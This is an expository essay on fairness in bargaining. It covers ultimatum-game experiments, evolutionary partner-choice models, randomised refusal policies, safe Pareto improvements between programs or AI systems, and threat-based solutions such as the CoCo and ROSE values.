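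Kohnz applies this idea to an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher in which a responder could refuse and get 10 while the proposer got nothing. The proposer could offer 12 or 15 out of 20. Responders rejected 24% of the offers of 12 and 4% of the offers of 15. The Fehr and Schmidt model cannot explain the rejections of 12, because refusing left the responder 2 worse off and widened the gap between the players from 4 to 10. Falk and colleagues concluded that some responders were spiteful and wanted to be further ahead. Kohnz's explanation is that an offer of 15 split the surplus equally, while 12 gave the responder less than half of it. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

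When neither player had an outside option and the proposer could offer 2 or 5 out of 10, responders rejected 56% of the offers of 2. Accepting the lower offer gave the responder a gain of 2 and the proposer a gain of 8, both in this version and in the one with outside options. If responders had judged offers only by gains over the outside options, the rejection rates should have been similar in the two versions. Many responders therefore seem to care about the final amounts as well.

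Riedl and Výrašteková (2002), in *Social Preferences in Three-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments*, found a further problem for models of inequality aversion. One proposer divided a sum among three people, and either responder could reject the division and leave the proposer with nothing. The experimenters varied what a rejection did to the other responder, who might lose everything, keep the offered share, or receive the rejecting responder's share as well. Responders rejected significantly fewer proposals when a rejection made the other responder considerably better off. About half of the responders took the other responder's share into account, some rejecting proposals that gave the other too little and some rejecting proposals that gave the other too much. Only one responder's behaviour fully matched any of the inequality-aversion models tested.

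### How outside options could create a norm of fairness

These models of preferences describe standards of fairness but do not explain where they come from, so some researchers have looked for an evolutionary explanation. However, low offers tend to evolve if a responder who refuses simply loses the money. Krakovská and Hanel (2025), in *More Than Opinions*, simulated populations whose members inherited, with small errors, how much they would offer and how little they would accept. In the version where anyone could meet anyone, offers evolved to between 3% and 9% of the reward in every population that survived.

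In *Social opportunities and the evolution of fairness* (2011), André and Baumard proposed that refusing can be valuable because it leaves a responder free to enter another interaction. In the simplest version, two people meet and a coin toss decides which of them proposes how to divide 10. If the responder refuses, both look for new partners, and the delay reduces whatever they get next by 10%.

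Suppose the usual offer is 1. If Ruth refuses it, she is equally likely to be the proposer next time and keep 9 or to be the responder and get 1. Her average is 5, which is worth 4.5 after the delay, so she should refuse an offer of 1. The average would also be 5 if the usual offer were 2 or 3, because the two shares always add up to 10. Natural selection therefore favours responders who turn down anything below 4.5.

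Once responders behave this way, a proposer who offers less than 4.5 has to look for another partner, which is worth 4.5 to him. He keeps 5.5 if he offers 4.5, and he has no reason to offer more. If the delay reduces the next payoff by only 1%, offers rise to 4.95, and they approach half as the loss from changing partners shrinks.

The coin toss matters because it gives both players the same outside option. In many animal and human groups, stronger individuals would usually get to propose. In *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners*, Debove, Baumard and André (2015) modelled a population whose members differed in strength and found that strong individuals still came to share equally with weak ones. The result held for different population sizes and proportions of weak individuals.

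A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a fifth of the population is weak and the strong always propose when they meet the weak. When two weak people meet, a coin toss decides who proposes, so each expects 5. Let w be what a new encounter is worth to a weak person. With a delay cost of 1%, a strong proposer has to offer a weak responder 0.99w, so

w = 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.99w.

This gives w ≈ 4.81, so strong players offer weak players about 4.76. Weak players do nearly as well as strong ones because they lose little by waiting to meet each other. If each delay reduces payoffs by 10%, however, the offer falls to about 3.2. If the population has only one weak player, he never meets another and the offer falls to zero.

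The right to leave also helps whoever has it. Krakovská and Hanel describe a model by Miyaji and colleagues in which players could replace the partners they were linked to. Offers became very generous when dissatisfied responders could do this, and greedy when dissatisfied proposers could. A fair division therefore seems to depend on both sides having similar alternatives, which the freedom to change partners does not guarantee.

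Experiments suggest that people choose partners partly for their fairness. Raihani and Barclay (2016), in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, used a modified version of the dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has no say. When two potential partners were equally fair, people typically preferred the richer one. Given a choice between a rich, stingy partner and a poor, fair one, they put fairness first, especially if wealth was likely to change. This supports the idea that an unfair person can lose partners, but it does not show that human standards of fairness evolved for that reason.

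### The objection that bargaining power is not fairness

Suppose Ruth needs money tonight and Omar is offering the only work she can find. Together they can make 10. Omar could make 4 with somebody else, while Ruth would have nothing without his job. Splitting the surplus equally gives her 3, and dividing the 10 in proportion to their outside options gives her nothing. The equal split gives Ruth less as her outside option gets worse. If going hungry makes that option −2, she ends up with 2 instead of 3.

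The partner-choice calculation gives a similar result. If waiting for another partner would cost Ruth 90% of what she could get, she should accept anything above 0.5. Many people would call that offer exploitation. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, a review of research on the game, lists evidence that responders accept unfair offers when they see their own position as weak. Omar therefore could not use Ruth's acceptance as proof that his offer was fair, because it would show only that she needed the money.

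DeScioli (2013) makes a related objection to the theory of Baumard and colleagues, who explain fairness by partner choice. If the theory were right, supply and demand would determine what people judge to be fair, but people often consider prices in competitive markets unfair. Warneken (2013), in *From partner choice to equity*, argues that a willingness to set merit aside to help people in need is essential to human fairness. On that view, Ruth's hunger is a reason to offer her more.

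One reply is that people's sense of fairness was shaped by the alternatives they typically had while it was evolving, so their judgements need not depend on the alternatives in a particular case. Debove and colleagues describe insensitivity to power as a hallmark of human fairness, and say their model explains it. If weak individuals could usually find other partners, people may have evolved a tendency to share equally that persists even when someone like Ruth has nowhere else to go. This would explain why an offer of 0.5 seems unfair even though she would accept it. But the reply depends on what alternatives people had in the distant past, which is hard to establish. It also explains a preference for equal shares better than it explains giving extra to the needy.

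Another reply concerns unequal shares. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* points out that most evolutionary models treat fairness as equality and have not been tested on cases where fair shares might differ. It argues that when individuals can choose among partners, their other possible encounters determine what proportion each receives. This argument extends the theory to more kinds of division but also makes it more vulnerable to DeScioli's objection, since those encounters are a form of supply and demand.

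A defender of the theory can also separate the origin of a norm from its justification. Baumard, André and Sperber's *A mutualistic approach to morality* (2013) distinguishes the psychological question of how people make moral judgements from the evolutionary question of why humans have morality. Bargaining power could have helped produce a sense of fairness even if people don't consider it when they judge an offer, and neither fact would settle what Omar ought to pay. This answers the charge that the theory justifies exploitation, but not DeScioli's objection, which is about the judgements people make.

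Partner choice may also give Omar a selfish reason not to exploit Ruth, but only if other people hear how he treated her. Paying her 0.5 instead of 5 earns him an extra 4.5 once. If he normally makes 5 with a partner who trusts him and 4 otherwise, each partnership he loses reduces his earnings by 1, so he would have to lose five before exploiting her left him worse off.

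## Refusing offers that are unfair but better than nothing

Ruth can also try to protect herself from exploitation by refusing unfair offers. Suppose she and Omar play the ultimatum game once over 10, neither has an outside option, and he offers her 2. If she refuses, she gets nothing. But if Omar knows in advance that she would accept 2, he has no reason to offer more. If he knew that she would refuse anything below 5, he would offer 5. So even if Ruth doesn't care about fairness and wants only as much money as possible, it is unclear whether she should accept 2.

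### Choosing an act or a policy

Ruth's act is her reply to the offer Omar has already made, so it can't improve that offer. Her policy is a plan for replying to every offer she might receive, such as accepting 5 or more and refusing anything less. If Omar predicts her policy before he decides what to offer, it can lead him to make a better offer.

If Ruth could bind herself in front of Omar before he made an offer, most theories of rational choice would tell her to do so, because it would change what he offers. The theories disagree about a responder who has not bound herself but whose choice Omar can predict anyway. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky compares three of them:

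- **Causal decision theory** judges an act by what it causes. Accepting 1 leaves Ruth 1 richer than refusing it, so she should accept.
- **Evidential decision theory** judges an act by how good the news would be that she had done it. Ruth already knows the offer, so refusing would tell her nothing good about it, and she should accept.
- **Logical decision theory** treats her choice as the output of a reasoning process that Omar may have worked through himself. In its "updateless" versions, she follows the policy that would have been best before she saw the offer. She refuses low offers if that policy leads Omar to make better ones.

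A causal decision theorist can agree that Ruth would be richer if she were the kind of person who refuses, but still say that she should take the 2 now. Supporters of logical decision theory reply that a theory of rational choice should not leave people wishing they followed a different one.

Even if Ruth should choose a policy, it is not obvious why she should insist on 5. If Omar makes whatever offer is best for him given the policy he predicts, she would do better to refuse any offer below 9, and he would offer her 9. Omar could use the same argument to offer 1 whatever she plans to do. If both reason this way, she refuses his offer of 1 and neither gets anything.

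Yudkowsky argues that neither player should reward a demand for more than a fair share. Always refusing unfair offers would achieve this, but even a small disagreement about what is fair could then prevent a deal. If Ruth thought her fair share was 5 and Omar thought it was 4.99, they would lose the whole 10.

### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed a less wasteful rule. An agent may accept an unfair deal, but only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair one. To apply the rule, the agent must already have a way to determine the fair outcome.

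In his example, two players can get 12 each by cooperating for four rounds, or 8 each by never cooperating. The second player proposes a plan that gives the first 9 and the second 14. The first player should refuse, because accepting would reward the second for demanding more than 12. If the second player sincerely thinks that 11 and 13 would be fair, the two could still settle on a less productive plan that gives them 10 and 11. Both would do better than 8, but the second player would get less than 12 and so would not benefit from insisting on a different standard.

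In an ultimatum game, every accepted offer divides the full 10, so the players can't settle on a less productive plan. In a later form of the proposal, Ruth instead accepts an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that Omar gains nothing by making it. If 5 each is fair and Omar wants to keep 6, his expected payoff is 6 times the probability that she accepts, which is below 5 if that probability is slightly less than 5/6.

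Yudkowsky gives a formula for any offer q below 5:

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01.

With an exponent of exactly 1, Omar's expected payoff would be 5 whatever he offered. The extra 0.01 makes it fall slightly as his offer gets worse.

| Omar's offer | Chance that Ruth accepts | Omar's average payoff | Ruth's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 83% | 4.99 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 71% | 4.98 | 2.14 |
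| 2 | 62% | 4.98 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 55% | 4.97 | 0.55 |

If Ruth always refused offers below 5, an offer of 2 would give both players nothing. The randomised policy also removes Omar's reason to make that offer, but preserves most of the value if he makes it anyway. Real responders refuse more often than this policy would. In the data Yudkowsky cites, an offer of 3 earned proposers only 3.15 on average.

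Ruth might try a policy meant to get her more than half. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a blog post about the proposal, suggests accepting with a probability equal to the square of the share offered. Omar would then do best to offer her two thirds of the money. But she would accept that offer only four times in nine, so her average payoff would be about 3, less than the 5 she could have had.

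If Omar gave in, she would do better by announcing that she will refuse anything below 9. But he can randomise too. If he offers her 9 with a probability slightly below 5/9, and otherwise makes an offer she will refuse, she averages just under 5 and gains nothing by demanding 9. Yudkowsky concludes that when both sides behave this way, neither can profit by claiming more than the other considers fair. He acknowledges that this is an informal suggestion, and that nobody had derived it from a formal version of logical decision theory when he wrote.

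### When the proposer has an outside option

If Omar gets something after a refusal, refusing him costs him less, so Ruth has to refuse more often to deter the same demand. Let F be his fair payoff, K the amount he demands and d his outside option. If Ruth accepts with probability p, he expects pK + (1 − p)d. For this to be less than F,

p < (F − d) / (K − d).

Suppose the total is 10, Omar has an outside option of 2 and Ruth has none. If splitting the surplus equally is fair, Omar should get 2 plus half of 8, so F is 6. If he demands 8, Ruth's probability of accepting has to be below (6 − 2)/(8 − 2) = 2/3. If she forgot his outside option, she would accept with probability 6/8 = 0.75. He would then expect 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5, which is 0.5 more than a fair demand would earn him.

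The formula concerns only Omar's incentives, so it leaves out Ruth's outside option. That option can still affect what is fair, and she should never accept an offer worth less to her.

The formula also gives Omar a reason to exaggerate his outside option. If he has none but convinces Ruth that he can get 2 elsewhere, she will think 6 is his fair share and accept that demand every time. He gains 1 by lying, so Ruth should count only the alternatives she has reason to believe in.

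Omar's outside option may be to make the same demand of somebody else. In Yudkowsky's 2013 post, a seller responds to an unfairly low price by selling half as many paperclips. This does not deter a buyer who can get the other half from another seller at the same price.

Suppose Omar can approach a new responder after each refusal, but each delay reduces the value of what he gets by 10%. Every responder considers 5 each fair and accepts an offer of 4 with probability 5/6. If he keeps demanding 6 until someone accepts, he averages about 5.9, more than the 5 he would get from an even split. To deter him, responders have to count his next attempt as his outside option. If he can expect 5 from that attempt, it is worth 4.5 to him now, so the limit on their probability of accepting 4 falls from 5/6 to (5 − 4.5)/(6 − 4.5), or 1/3. If he lost nothing by finding a new partner, responders could deter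 him only by refusing 4 every time.

### When the two sides disagree about what is fair

Suppose Omar sincerely believes that he should get 6 and Ruth 4, while Ruth believes they should get 5 each. If he always offers her 4 and she accepts five times out of six, he averages 5 and she averages 3.33. Together, they lose 1.67 of the 10 on average.

Omar can reduce this loss without giving Ruth more than he thinks she deserves. Suppose he offers her 5 with probability 0.4 and 4 otherwise. Her average rises to 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3.33 = 4, the share he considers fair. He averages 5 whichever offer he makes, so the loss is now only 1.

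| What Omar considers his fair share | Average loss if Ruth always refuses offers below 5 | Average loss if only Ruth randomises | Average loss if both randomise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 10 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 8 | 10 | 3.8 | 3 |

The first two columns of losses assume that Omar always offers what he considers fair. All the figures for randomising use the limiting probabilities. In practice each player would stay slightly below those probabilities, so the losses would be slightly larger.

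When both randomise, each player gets about what the other considers that player's fair share. Stuart Armstrong proposed this outcome directly in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2013 post. The loss equals the amount by which the two claims together exceed the total, so it grows with the disagreement and can still be much of the money.

Other commenters objected that under Armstrong's rule, a player's claim affects only what the other player gets. Omar could raise his claim from 6 to 8, which would lower Ruth's payoff from 4 to 2 without changing his own. He might do this out of slight malice, or threaten it to extract concessions. Setting the probabilities a little below their limits gives each player a small reason not to exaggerate.

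Some waste may be unavoidable. According to Yudkowsky, Armstrong had proved that no bargaining solution can both always be efficient and give agents no incentive to lie about their utility functions. Yudkowsky designed his proposal to get as close to efficiency as possible while keeping incentives stable.

### When the proposer cannot see the policy

In a typical experiment, Omar knows nothing about Ruth except that she is a responder. His offer depends on what he expects of responders in general, so her policy does not affect it. Refusing an offer of 2 therefore leaves her 2 worse off, unless someone who hears about the refusal makes her a better offer later.

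Supporters of logical decision theory might reply that other responders reason as she does, so she is in effect choosing for all of them. This would help only if their choices were closely linked to hers and proposers knew it. Yudkowsky grants that people do not know each other's reasoning the way the agents in his analysis do, but he suggests that human responders may still have a good sense of the mix of people they are likely to meet.

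That mix changes how often Ruth should refuse. Suppose a fifth of responders accept anything and the rest follow her policy. If Omar cannot tell them apart and offers 3, he expects 7 × (0.2 + 0.8p). This is below 5 only if p is below about 0.64, compared with 0.71 if everyone followed her policy. If more than five sevenths of responders accepted anything, he would expect more than 5 from offering 3 even if all the others refused. So responders who always accept make things worse for everyone else, while those who refuse give up what they were offered and all responders benefit.

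Randomising adds another problem, because Omar has to believe that Ruth will stick to the result of the roll. When the result is "refuse", she can gain by pretending it was "accept". If he suspects this, he will treat her as someone who always accepts.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an attempt to use such a policy at work. Before a performance review, an employee told his boss how likely he was to stay after each possible rating:

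| Rating | Chance of staying |
|---|---|
| Highest | 100% |
| Average | 90% |
| Below average | 70% |
| Performance improvement plan | 50% |

He received an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss did not see the roll. The employee had offered a way to prove that the result was random, but the boss thought it unnecessary.

The story shows that someone can announce such a policy and follow it, but not that the policy improved his rating. He also chose the percentages without working out what the company would gain from underrating him, so they may not have removed its incentive to underrate him. He ran a risk analytics team, and one commenter warned that the same announcement would damage trust in many other workplaces.

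### When the proposer commits first

Suppose Omar irrevocably commits himself to offering only 2, then tells Ruth that it is too late for her policy to change his offer. If she follows it anyway and accepts with a probability just below 5/8, he expects just under 5 and has gained nothing by committing. If she exempted proposers who could not change their offers, proposers would have a reason to put themselves in that position. A company does something similar when it sends a negotiator who has no authority to improve its offer.

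This reply works only if Omar expected it when he committed. Suppose he thought there was a 70% chance that Ruth would accept anything and a 30% chance that she would refuse every unfair offer. He then expected 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 from committing to an offer of 2, more than the 5 he could get from a fair offer. If she does refuse, her refusal hurts them both but comes too late to change his decision. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, makes this point about conflict between AI systems. Conflict may leave every agent worse off, but agents who are uncertain about each other may still think beforehand that the risk is worth taking.

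Both players can also argue for ignoring the other's commitment. Ruth does not want her reply to depend on whether Omar has committed, because that would encourage him to commit. Omar likewise wants to make his offer without regard to her policy, since responding to it would encourage her to adopt a demanding one. DiGiovanni argues that updateless reasoning does not remove this incentive, and sees no strong reason to expect advanced AI systems to agree on what counts as a fair demand.

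DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes how two such systems could fail. Each can bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, but needs time to check what the other has done. Both may bind their successors before either check is complete, and the demands then add up to 120%. A clause withdrawing the demand if the other side's is incompatible would prevent this, but a rival who expected it could safely demand more.

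Ruth's randomised policy handles the problem better than a fixed demand. If she meets a proposer committed to offering 2, they still agree about five times out of eight. But she would need to be confident in her idea of fairness, because a proposer who considers 2 fair will think she is the one making an unreasonable commitment.

### When the offer was an honest mistake

Omar might offer 4 because he misjudged how much work Ruth had done. If she always refused unfair offers, they would lose the whole 10 because of his mistake. With the randomised policy, they lose 1.67 on average. She does not need to know why he offered 4, which is useful because he could always claim it was a mistake. If she accepted that excuse every time, he would gain 1 each time he used it.

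When they can talk, Ruth should first explain what the proposer has missed and let him revise the offer. In a one-shot game, she could allow for error by treating anything above 4.8 as fair. But a proposer who knew about this allowance would offer 4.8 deliberately.

Ruth may also be the one who is mistaken. If Omar did more of the work and 6 is his fair share, she refuses a fair offer one time in six. The policy limits the damage from her error but does not correct it.

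Some low offers give the responder no reason to refuse. Yudkowsky cites an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher in which responders were much more likely to accept 2 out of 10 when they knew that the proposer could not offer more. Refusing would not have discouraged anything, because a better offer was impossible. For the same reason, nobody should turn down a small harvest because it seems unfair. Ruth needs to distinguish such limits from ones that Omar created to influence her.

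### Reducing the cost of failed bargains

Randomised refusal still destroys some deals. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies a way to make failed bargaining less harmful without first deciding what is fair. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the players bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery in which each has the same chance of getting it as it would in a war.

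In the model, sometimes called open-source bargaining, each player submits a computer program that reads the other's code and then chooses an action. In one example, two people want to meet. If they meet in slot 1, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. Slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and slot 3 gives each of them 1. They get nothing if their programs choose different slots. If each expects the other's program to give way, one submits "always slot 1" and the other "always slot 2", and they never meet.

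A renegotiation program adds a second stage to such a strategy:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it follows its original strategy.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both followed their original strategies.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, it carries out the improvement. Otherwise it keeps the original outcome.

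Here, both programs could replace a missed meeting with slot 3. But the players might want different improvements, and then they would face the same bargaining problem again. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program list a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, a selection rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap.

Their main theorem says that, under certain assumptions, players have no reason to avoid programs that guarantee each of them at least the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1 for each player. To get this guarantee, a player adds to the set fallback outcomes that give the other side no more than that side's minimum, or no more than it would have had anyway. This resembles Yudkowsky's rule, since a player accepts a worse result only where the other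 side should not profit from having caused it.

The guarantee doesn't help Ruth or Omar in the ultimatum game. Giving all 10 to one player is efficient, so the lowest efficient payoff for each is zero, the same as they get from a refusal. The guarantee helps when having no deal is worse than giving in completely. Suppose that without a deal they go to court, where each has an even chance of winning the 10 and pays 7 in costs. Each then expects −2, and the guarantee raises this to 0.

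They could do better by agreeing to toss a coin for the 10 whenever talks fail, which would give each 5 on average. But if Ruth thinks she would win in court 70% of the time, she may insist on a coin weighted towards her. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players do not always have a reason to accept improvements beyond the guaranteed minimum.

### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The theorem assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, submit their programs at the same time and can read each other's programs exactly. It also assumes that a player includes extra outcomes in the set when they would expect to do equally well with or without them. The most questionable assumption is that each player is certain the other's program will not bargain harder against a program that offers a fallback.

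The court example shows why it might. Suppose Omar can get 5 for certain by making a fair demand, or demand 8 and risk a failure. If failure means −2, demanding 8 is better on average only if Ruth is more than 70% likely to accept. If her program guarantees him 0 after a failure, that threshold falls to 62.5%, so the fallback makes an aggressive demand less risky.

DiGiovanni acknowledges this problem in the agenda, writing that the published algorithm needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally and so "invites exploitation". DiGiovanni proposes offering the fallback only to a program that does not bargain harder against agents that use safe Pareto improvements. A program that bargained harder would then lose the protection that made doing so attractive. DiGiovanni considers this repair promising but has not yet checked that it works formally.

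"Bargaining harder" can be defined in more than one way. Suppose Omar demands 6 whether or not Ruth's program can renegotiate, but would have demanded only 5 if he had known from the start that it could not. His demand does not depend on whether she takes part in renegotiation, but the prospect of renegotiation has still raised it. DiGiovanni leaves open whether Ruth should object to this.

Researchers are also trying to reduce the need to read code in advance. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (*Promises Made, Promises Kept*, 2025) study safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify only afterwards. In some cases they find efficient methods for deciding whether such an improvement exists, but they show that in others the problem is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case quickly.

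The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports initial work to test whether current AI models will make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements later. It also reports that a shortage of research capacity is holding the programme back.

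## Threats that lower the value of refusing

In the court example, both players lose money if talks fail, but neither has arranged this to get a better deal. A player can also make refusal worse for the other side on purpose. The result is a threat point, a disagreement point that someone has chosen or worsened to gain in the bargain.

Suppose Bob can do one of three things, while Alice can do nothing except pay him. The payoffs are sums of money, and neither cares about anything else.

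| Bob's act | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Help | 10 | −2 | 8 |
| Harm | −20 | −1 | −21 |

If they had never met, each would have 0, so Bob is opting out if he does nothing and punishing Alice if he harms her. Their combined payoff is highest when Bob helps, at 8 more than when he does nothing. If they split that surplus equally, each gets 4, so Alice pays Bob 6 for his help.

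### Choosing a threat

Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe Nash's 1953 model of threats as a two-stage game. In the first stage, each player commits to an act they will carry out if there is no deal. In the second, the players receive the Nash bargaining solution, with the payoffs from those acts as the disagreement point. Each player therefore chooses a threat for its effect on the final bargain.

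When players can pay each other, the Nash solution splits the surplus over the threat point equally. Alice's best threat is to pay nothing, and Bob has three threats to choose from.

| What Bob commits to if there is no deal | Payoffs without a deal (Alice, Bob) | Payoffs after a deal (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 and 0 | 4 and 4 |
| Help | 10 and −2 | 10 and −2 |
| Harm | −20 and −1 | −5.5 and 13.5 |

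Bob's best threat is to harm Alice, even though this gives the two of them the lowest combined payoff of anything he could do. With this threat, their combined payoff without a deal is −21. An agreement is worth 29 more than that, and each of them gets half of the 29 in addition to what they would get if Bob carried out the threat. Under the agreement, Bob helps Alice instead of harming her, and she pays him 15.5.

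If harming Alice lowers her payoff by D and Bob's by c, the threat raises Bob's payoff from 4 to 4 + (D − c)/2, as long as D is larger than c. Each extra unit of threatened damage to Alice adds half a unit to his payoff.

Alice's maximin value is −20, because Bob can harm her whatever she does. The deal gives her 14.5 more than that, so it meets the participation condition if Bob would harm her for refusing. But it leaves her 5.5 worse off than if she had never met Bob, and worse off than in the only equilibrium without bargaining, in which Bob does nothing. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) notes that Nash's solution with threats can have this result even with only two players.

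In the model, Bob's commitment binds him. If it did not, he would rather do nothing once Alice had refused, because harming her would lower his payoff by 1. If she thinks he would harm her with probability q, refusing is worth −20q to her, and she should pay the 15.5 only if q is above 0.275.

Abreu and Pearce give a reason why Bob might carry out the threat without such a commitment. In their model, players receive payoffs in every round until they sign a binding contract. There is a small chance that each player follows a fixed strategy, and ordinary players can imitate people who do. Many divisions would be possible in equilibrium without that chance, but its presence lets a player secure almost the payoff from Nash's model by demanding exactly that payoff and carrying out Nash's threat in every round until the other side gives in. Bob would have to harm Alice round after round to protect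 a reputation for stubbornness. The result requires that the players are equally patient and that some people might really be this stubborn.

### The CoCo value

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, derive the same division in fewer steps. They split every game into a part where the players' interests coincide and a part where they conflict. In the first part, both players receive the average of their two payoffs. In the second, each receives the difference between their own payoff and that average. Helping, for example, gives each player 4 in the first part, and gives Alice 6 and Bob −6 in the second.

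The cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, adds the best result of the first part to the result of a fight over the second:

Alice: T/2 + v/2

Bob: T/2 − v/2

Here T is the largest total the players can reach together, and v is the value of a zero-sum game in which Alice tries to maximize her payoff minus Bob's and Bob tries to minimize it. That difference is 0 if Bob does nothing, 12 if he helps Alice and −19 if he harms her. He would harm her, so v is −19, and Alice gets 4 − 9.5 = −5.5 while Bob gets 4 + 9.5 = 13.5. The players never play the zero-sum game; it only measures their relative strength.

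In many games the threat is ordinary competition. Kalai and Kalai describe two hot-dog sellers who each choose between a beach and an airport. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn 50 and 100. If the first seller goes to the airport instead, the two earn 40 and 200. Under the CoCo value, the first seller goes to the airport and the second pays them 55, so they end up with 95 and 145, each 45 more than they would earn by competing.

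Kalai and Kalai prove that the CoCo value is the only rule with a certain set of properties. When the players know all the payoffs, five are enough:

- The players reach the largest possible total.
- Adding a constant to one player's payoffs adds the same constant to that player's result.
- If one player does better than the other in every outcome, that player's result is at least as high as the other's.
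- Adding an act that only duplicates a mixture of existing acts changes nothing.
- A player never loses by gaining an act.

The third property limits which threats work. If Bob lost 25 by harming Alice, he would end up 5 behind her, whereas doing nothing would leave them level. No act would put him ahead of her, so the threat would gain him nothing and the CoCo value would be 4 each. Kalai and Kalai contrast this with a common alternative that gives each player their maximin value plus half the remaining surplus. Alice's maximin value is −20 and Bob's is 0, so this gives her −6 and him 14, however much he would lose by harming her.

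They defend the last property with a story about two neighbours who share a lawn. If exactly one of them waters it, that neighbour gains 1 and the other gains 5; otherwise, neither gains anything. The CoCo value is 3 each, so the one who waters receives a payment of 2. If one neighbour's sprinkler breaks, the other would still water the lawn to gain 1, so the neighbour with the broken sprinkler might expect to get 5 without paying. But if having a broken sprinkler raised a neighbour's payoff from 3 to 5, each would want to break their own first. The CoCo value stays at 3 each, so neither has that incentive.

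The neighbour who can still water could also commit herself by leaving her gardener an irrevocable instruction to water only if the other neighbour pays 4. Kalai and Kalai argue that a rule has to balance such competing commitments. They accept that the answer might be different if she owned the lawn and the other neighbour only enjoyed looking at it, because charging him could then seem unfair.

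### Agreeing to arbitration

Kalai and Kalai also ask whether players would accept this value voluntarily. In one of their procedures, each player says whether they will take part and, at the same time, commits to an action to take if either says no. If both say yes, they cooperate, and a payment adjusts their shares based on those actions.

In one equilibrium, Bob commits to harming Alice and both say yes. Alice gets −5.5, which is better than the −20 she would get by saying no. In another equilibrium, both say no and Bob does nothing, so each gets 0. Alice prefers the second equilibrium, but she cannot bring it about alone if Bob has already committed to harming her, because he can still do so after she refuses arbitration. Kalai and Kalai prove that equilibria of both kinds exist in general.

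### The reward for inventing threats

The CoCo value gives people a reason to look for new ways to hurt each other. If Bob could not harm Alice, he would pay up to 9.5 for the ability to do so, even though he would never use it. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* (Diffractor, 2022) gives a simple case in which one player acquires an option that they do not care about but that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid. The first player can then demand $500 for not using it.

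Diffractor traces the problem to the property that a player never loses by gaining an extra option. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If one car has no steering wheel, through no fault of its driver, a sensible opponent swerves. Giving that driver a steering wheel leaves them worse off, because the opponent can then expect them to swerve some of the time. Similarly, Alice might pay a lot to someone who had no choice but to harm her unless she paid, but less to someone who could leave her alone.

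One possible fix is to require the fallback to be an equilibrium, so that each player's action is a best response if talks fail. Diffractor suggests using correlated equilibria, in which the players can choose their actions according to a shared random signal and neither gains by deviating. In the example, Bob's fallback is then to do nothing, and each player gets 4.

The repair has two weaknesses. Many games have several such equilibria, and the players may disagree about which to use. A tiny change in payoffs can also change the result abruptly. If harming Alice gave Bob −0.01, he would still prefer to do nothing, and each player would get 4. If it gave him 0.01, harming her would become his fallback, and Alice would get about −6 and Bob about 14.

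A commenter also questioned the reasoning behind the repair. If Bob is choosing a policy in advance, he may do best to commit to harm because the threat gets him a better bargain, even though he would regret carrying it out. Another suggestion was to base the fallback on what has happened when bargaining failed, but this would be hard to measure where people nearly always reach agreement.

### The ROSE value

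In 2022, Diffractor proposed a different rule, the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value. When only Bob can act and Alice can only pay, it gives Bob what he would get from his own favourite act and gives Alice the rest. His favourite act is doing nothing, which gives him 0. Alice pays him 2 to cover the cost of helping, perhaps with a cent added so that he prefers helping, which leaves her with 8 and him with 0.

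The next table shows how the two rules respond when Bob can do more damage, always at a cost of 1 to himself.

| Damage Bob can do to Alice | CoCo value (Alice, Bob) | ROSE value (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 and 4 | 8 and 0 |
| 20 | −5.5 and 13.5 | 8 and 0 |
| 1,000 | −495.5 and 503.5 | 8 and 0 |

Diffractor proves that in one-sided games like this, only the ROSE value satisfies five axioms:

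- **Maximin:** each player gets at least their maximin value.
- **Efficiency:** the players reach the largest possible total.
- **Redundancy:** adding an act that duplicates existing ones changes nothing.
- **Monotonicity for Bob:** Bob never loses by gaining an act.
- **Threat resistance:** giving the players costless ways to destroy payoffs, which they can combine with any act, changes nothing.

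The proof starts with a simpler game and turns it into the original one:

1. Suppose Bob can only help or press a button that gives Alice 8 and himself 0. Alice gets at least 8 whatever he does, and he can guarantee himself 0 by pressing the button. The largest possible total is 8, so the solution has to be 8 for Alice and 0 for Bob.
2. Now let Bob also destroy any amount of either player's payoff, at no cost. By threat resistance, the solution stays the same.
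3. Add the acts of doing nothing and harming. Bob could already produce both results, by pressing the button and then destroying 8 of Alice's payoff, or 28 of hers and 1 of his own. The new acts are redundant, so the solution still does not change.
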